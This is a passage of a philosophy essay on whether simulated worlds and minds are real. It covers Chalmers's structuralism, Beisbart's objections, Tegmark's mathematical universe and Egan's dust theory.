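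The conclusion also concerns the inhabitants' own claims. In *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism*, Chalmers says that if we are not in a simulation, a virtual table may not count as a table for us. The same applies to rain. The simulated woman is right when she says "It's raining", because she has always used the word for simulated rain, and the engineer is also right that there is no rain in the computer. Searle's remark about the storm is therefore compatible with Chalmers's view.

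The simulated world also gives the woman's words something to refer to, which Searle said the symbols in his room lacked. Simulated rain causes her to say "rain", and it also does what she thinks rain does, falling from clouds and cooling her skin. Chalmers doesn't think the causal link is enough on its own. Early chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. A real chemical process may have caused them to use it, but the word referred to nothing, because no substance did what they thought phlogiston did.

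It is less obvious that anything in the computer really falls, because the memory cells for the cloud needn't be above those for the ground. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, answers that space is whatever plays the role of space. Part of that role is that nearby things affect each other more, and that things a certain distance away cause experiences of that distance. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objects with the example of a two-dimensional world of sounds that affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, but it isn't a direction in space.

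Chalmers replies that if pitch also caused people to experience things as near or far, they could reasonably conclude that one dimension of their space was made of pitch. He is less sure about the case where pitch causes no such experiences. Likewise, if the simulated woman has no experiences, the numbers in the computer play only part of the role of space, and it is less clear that her world contains real distances.

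So Chalmers's argument can't show that she has experiences. He says this kind of structuralism "doesn't work for consciousness", because he doesn't think being conscious consists in playing a causal role. He believes that a natural law connects experience with the right organization, and he relies on separate arguments for this, such as the one about replacing neurons. Stoljar, in *Chalmers v Chalmers*, argues that this kind of structuralism is inconsistent with Chalmers's dualism, the view that experience is something in addition to the physical. Chalmers does at least include experience among the basic terms of his theory and doesn't try to define it by structure.

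Beisbart (2019) doubts that even simulated rain is real. *Virtual Realism* imagines a girl called Tina who asks for a cat at Christmas and gets a headset that shows a virtual one. Chalmers would say that the virtual cat is a real digital object, roughly a data structure in the computer. Tina points out that her father, who helps scientists run simulations, must then deal with real virtual galaxies and markets every day. Beisbart thinks this view implies far too many real objects, and he prefers to say that the cat and the galaxies belong to fictional models, which the computer describes.

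The extra objects seem harmless if a virtual galaxy is only a pattern of charge with certain effects, since nobody claims that it shines or has a galaxy's gravity. Chalmers defended and clarified his view in *The Virtual as the Digital*. But Tina's disappointment is reasonable, because even if what she has is real, it isn't what she meant by a cat.

### Structure has to be the structure of something

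There must be more to the physical world than structure, because pure structure is too easy to find. Three railway stations in a row have a logical structure in which the first is linked to the second and the second to the third. We can also define a relation that holds between a spoon and a shoe, between the shoe and a lemon, and between nothing else. These three objects then have the same structure as the stations, even though no railway connects them.

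The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, a purely structural description specifies little more than the number of objects. The same weakness let Searle claim that his wall was running a word-processing program. Chalmers deals with both problems by requiring real causes and effects, so pairing a spoon with a shoe isn't enough if moving the spoon has no effect on the shoe.

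*Is it a Problem that Physics is Mathematical?* accepts that adding causes avoids Newman's problem but argues that doing so leads to a vicious regress or a circle. For example, if charge is only what pushes other charges, and a push is only what changes a thing's motion, each gets its nature from something else, and we never reach anything that has a nature of its own. Some philosophers conclude that physical things must have an inner nature that physics doesn't describe. *A Sketch of Reality* (2020) similarly divides everything that exists into a region of pure structure, which contains mathematical systems, and a region that has more than structure.

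Chalmers can accept such inner natures. He says mass is whatever property plays the role of mass, which leaves open whether that property has a hidden nature.

If experience depends on inner natures, a simulation could copy a brain's structure and still lack its experience. But a running computer is made of electrons and atomic nuclei, as a brain is, and whatever inner nature an electron has in a neuron, it presumably also has in a chip. So requiring that a structure be physically realized rules out experience in an equation that nobody runs, but not in a simulation on a real machine. To rule out the simulation too, a critic has to add that the inner natures must be combined as they are in a brain.

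### Brains and galaxies on the same computer

Beisbart's 2014 paper gives a reason to think they aren't combined in the right way. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of people like us, we are probably simulated ourselves. Bostrom assumes that experience doesn't depend on the material a system is made of. Beisbart accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that a computer running a brain simulation has a brain's structure.

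He grants that when the brain goes from one state to the next, the computer goes from a state that stands for the first to a state that stands for the second. But this compares only whole states. In the galaxy being simulated, for example, the pull of all the other particles explains where a particle goes next. In the computer, the immediate cause of a new value in a register is the contents of a few other registers and the part of the hardware that stores the program. Nothing in the galaxy corresponds to the program, and the computer may keep the same variable in different places at different times.

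Beisbart then presents a dilemma. The computer states that stand for conscious brain states have nothing simple in common at the level of hardware. He compares them to things that are "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Nobody expects such an odd category to matter in nature. But if only the hardware's natural properties matter, a computer that simulates a brain is much like one that simulates a galaxy, so either both are conscious or neither is.

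A functionalist can agree that an arbitrary grouping is like "grue" but deny that a brain simulation needs one. In a simple simulation of 1,000 particles, changing one stored position changes the forces on the other 999 at the next step. In a brain simulation, changing one neuron's stored voltage may affect no other neuron until that neuron fires, and then it affects only the neurons that receive its spike. An engineer could tell the two programs apart by making such changes, without knowing what any of the numbers represent. The two runs therefore differ physically, even though the same chip carries out both.

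The category also doesn't have to be simple to matter. The physical states in which a laptop has saved a letter have little in common as hardware, but whether the laptop is in one of them determines whether the letter will still be there tomorrow.

Beisbart is right that causation in the computer takes a different route than in a brain. Neurons also affect each other through intermediate steps, involving released chemicals and receptors, but those steps belong to a particular connection, whereas a processor uses the same circuits for every connection. Functionalists and proponents of integrated information theory disagree about whether this difference matters. Beisbart objects only to general-purpose machines, and allows that hardware whose parts are connected like neurons might be similar enough to a brain.

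### Do the equations have to be run?

If structure were enough for experience, a physical computer might be unnecessary, because the equations already have the structure. The physicist Max Tegmark (2007) accepts something close to this about the whole universe. In *Shut up and calculate*, he proposes that physical reality is a mathematical structure, which he defines as a set of abstract entities with relations between them.

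*The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark's longer paper, asks whether a simulation needs to be run at all. Time inside a simulation doesn't depend on how fast the computer works. Physicists can also treat the whole history of a universe as a single four-dimensional object. A computer could therefore store that history without calculating one moment from another, and its role would be "not to compute the history of our universe, but to specify it". The laws and the starting conditions might fit on a memory stick. Tegmark finds it absurd that whether a universe is real could depend on whether a memory stick exists. He concludes that the universe described on the memory stick exists whether or not the memory stick does, and that every other mathematical structure exists too.

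A more direct argument also leads from an ordinary brain simulation to a single number. At any moment, the computer's memory is a long string of bits, which is also one very large whole number. The program turns each number into the next, so ten minutes of a simulated life are a list of numbers. Suppose a second program just reads that list from a disk. Next, someone writes the list on paper. Then they write only the first number and the rule, because these determine the rest. Finally, they write nothing, because the numbers exist whether or not anyone writes them down. If the mind survives every stage, it exists as a number and a rule, without a computer.

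*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) objects that a string of bits specifies a universe only in a given language. With a suitable language, the single digit 0 could specify any universe. The language would itself need a specification in some other language, and so on forever. This is a good objection to the view that writing down the string creates the mind. It is weaker against Tegmark, who thinks the structure exists whether or not anybody describes it.

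*And the math will set you free* (2015) objects instead that Tegmark's hypothesis predicts almost nothing about our universe except that it is complex enough to contain intelligent beings like us. Tegmark replies to similar critics that many things people can imagine are not well-defined mathematical structures. Requiring such a structure excludes some universes but leaves a vast number that look nothing like ours.

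### Egan's dust

Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* imagines another way a simulated mind could exist without a computer. The character Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then calculates the seconds in between backward, but the copy notices nothing unusual. Durham concludes that the states of a mind needn't be near one another or in the right order. They could be scattered like dust across the universe, and any events that fit the pattern would be enough to make up the mind.

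In *The Dust Theory*, Egan admits that the experiment would almost certainly be impossible as he wrote it, because nobody could calculate the copy's state at ten seconds without first calculating the states in between. The computer could get around this by first calculating the states in an obscure code and then producing the normal versions in any order. But the experiment would still prove nothing, because the copy's final memories would be the same whatever had happened along the way.

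A natural objection is that the scattered states don't cause one another. Egan answers that, according to the theory, causality is only correlation between states. He says he has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but he doesn't take the theory very seriously, because our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement containing an observer existed, most observers would see chaos around them.

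Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe what an observer sees next, and only one combination continues the regular pattern. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, so if each counts equally, almost every observer should see the pattern break. We see it continue, which is strong evidence against the theory under that way of counting, although nobody knows the right way to count. Tegmark faces the same difficulty and treats it as unsolved.

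A commenter in *getting over dust theory* ignores scattered minds because nobody can interact with them. That is a sensible practical reason not to worry about them, but it doesn't show that they don't exist.

### What a physical run adds

A functionalist can reject the first step of the argument that reduces the simulation to a single number. When a program reads the numbers from a disk, none of them produces the next, so the sequence is a recording. The same objection applies to the paper list.

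The number with its rule is a harder case. Suppose the rule doubles a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 7. Starting from 3, it gives 6, 5 and then 3 again. Starting from 4, it gives 1, 2 and then 4 again. The rule covers every starting number, so the mathematics, unlike a recording, includes what would have happened from a different starting number. Counterfactual behavior therefore can't be all that a physical run adds.

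The mathematics, like the equation for the cooling tea, contains no events. The rule pairs 3 with 6, but a stored 3 helps to bring about a 6 only in a physical run. According to *Information, computation, and reality* (2022), a blog post about *Reality+*, Chalmers sees computers as causation machines and rejects the view that reality is pure mathematics, because the structures that physics describes must be causal. The post questions whether this works, since causality is arguably just another relation.

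If causality is a relation, a functionalist can still deny that scattered dust contains a mind. On most accounts that reduce causes to regular patterns, one event causes another only if general laws connect them. The laws that connect a memory cell's charge at one moment with its charge at the next apply to charges everywhere. No such law connects a speck of dust in one galaxy with the speck in another that supposedly contains the mind's next state, so someone would have to list the connections one by one.

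This reply doesn't work against Tegmark, because a mathematical universe can have general laws too. A functionalist has to insist that the events in a computer are concrete in a way that numbers are not, and it is hard to define "concrete" without repeating the claim. The disagreement would matter in practice if an engineer stopped the program while the simulated woman had a headache. A functionalist who thinks the program must physically run would say that her pain stops. If Tegmark is right, the structure in which her headache continues exists anyway, and stopping the program only prevents people in our world from talking to her or turning off the rain.
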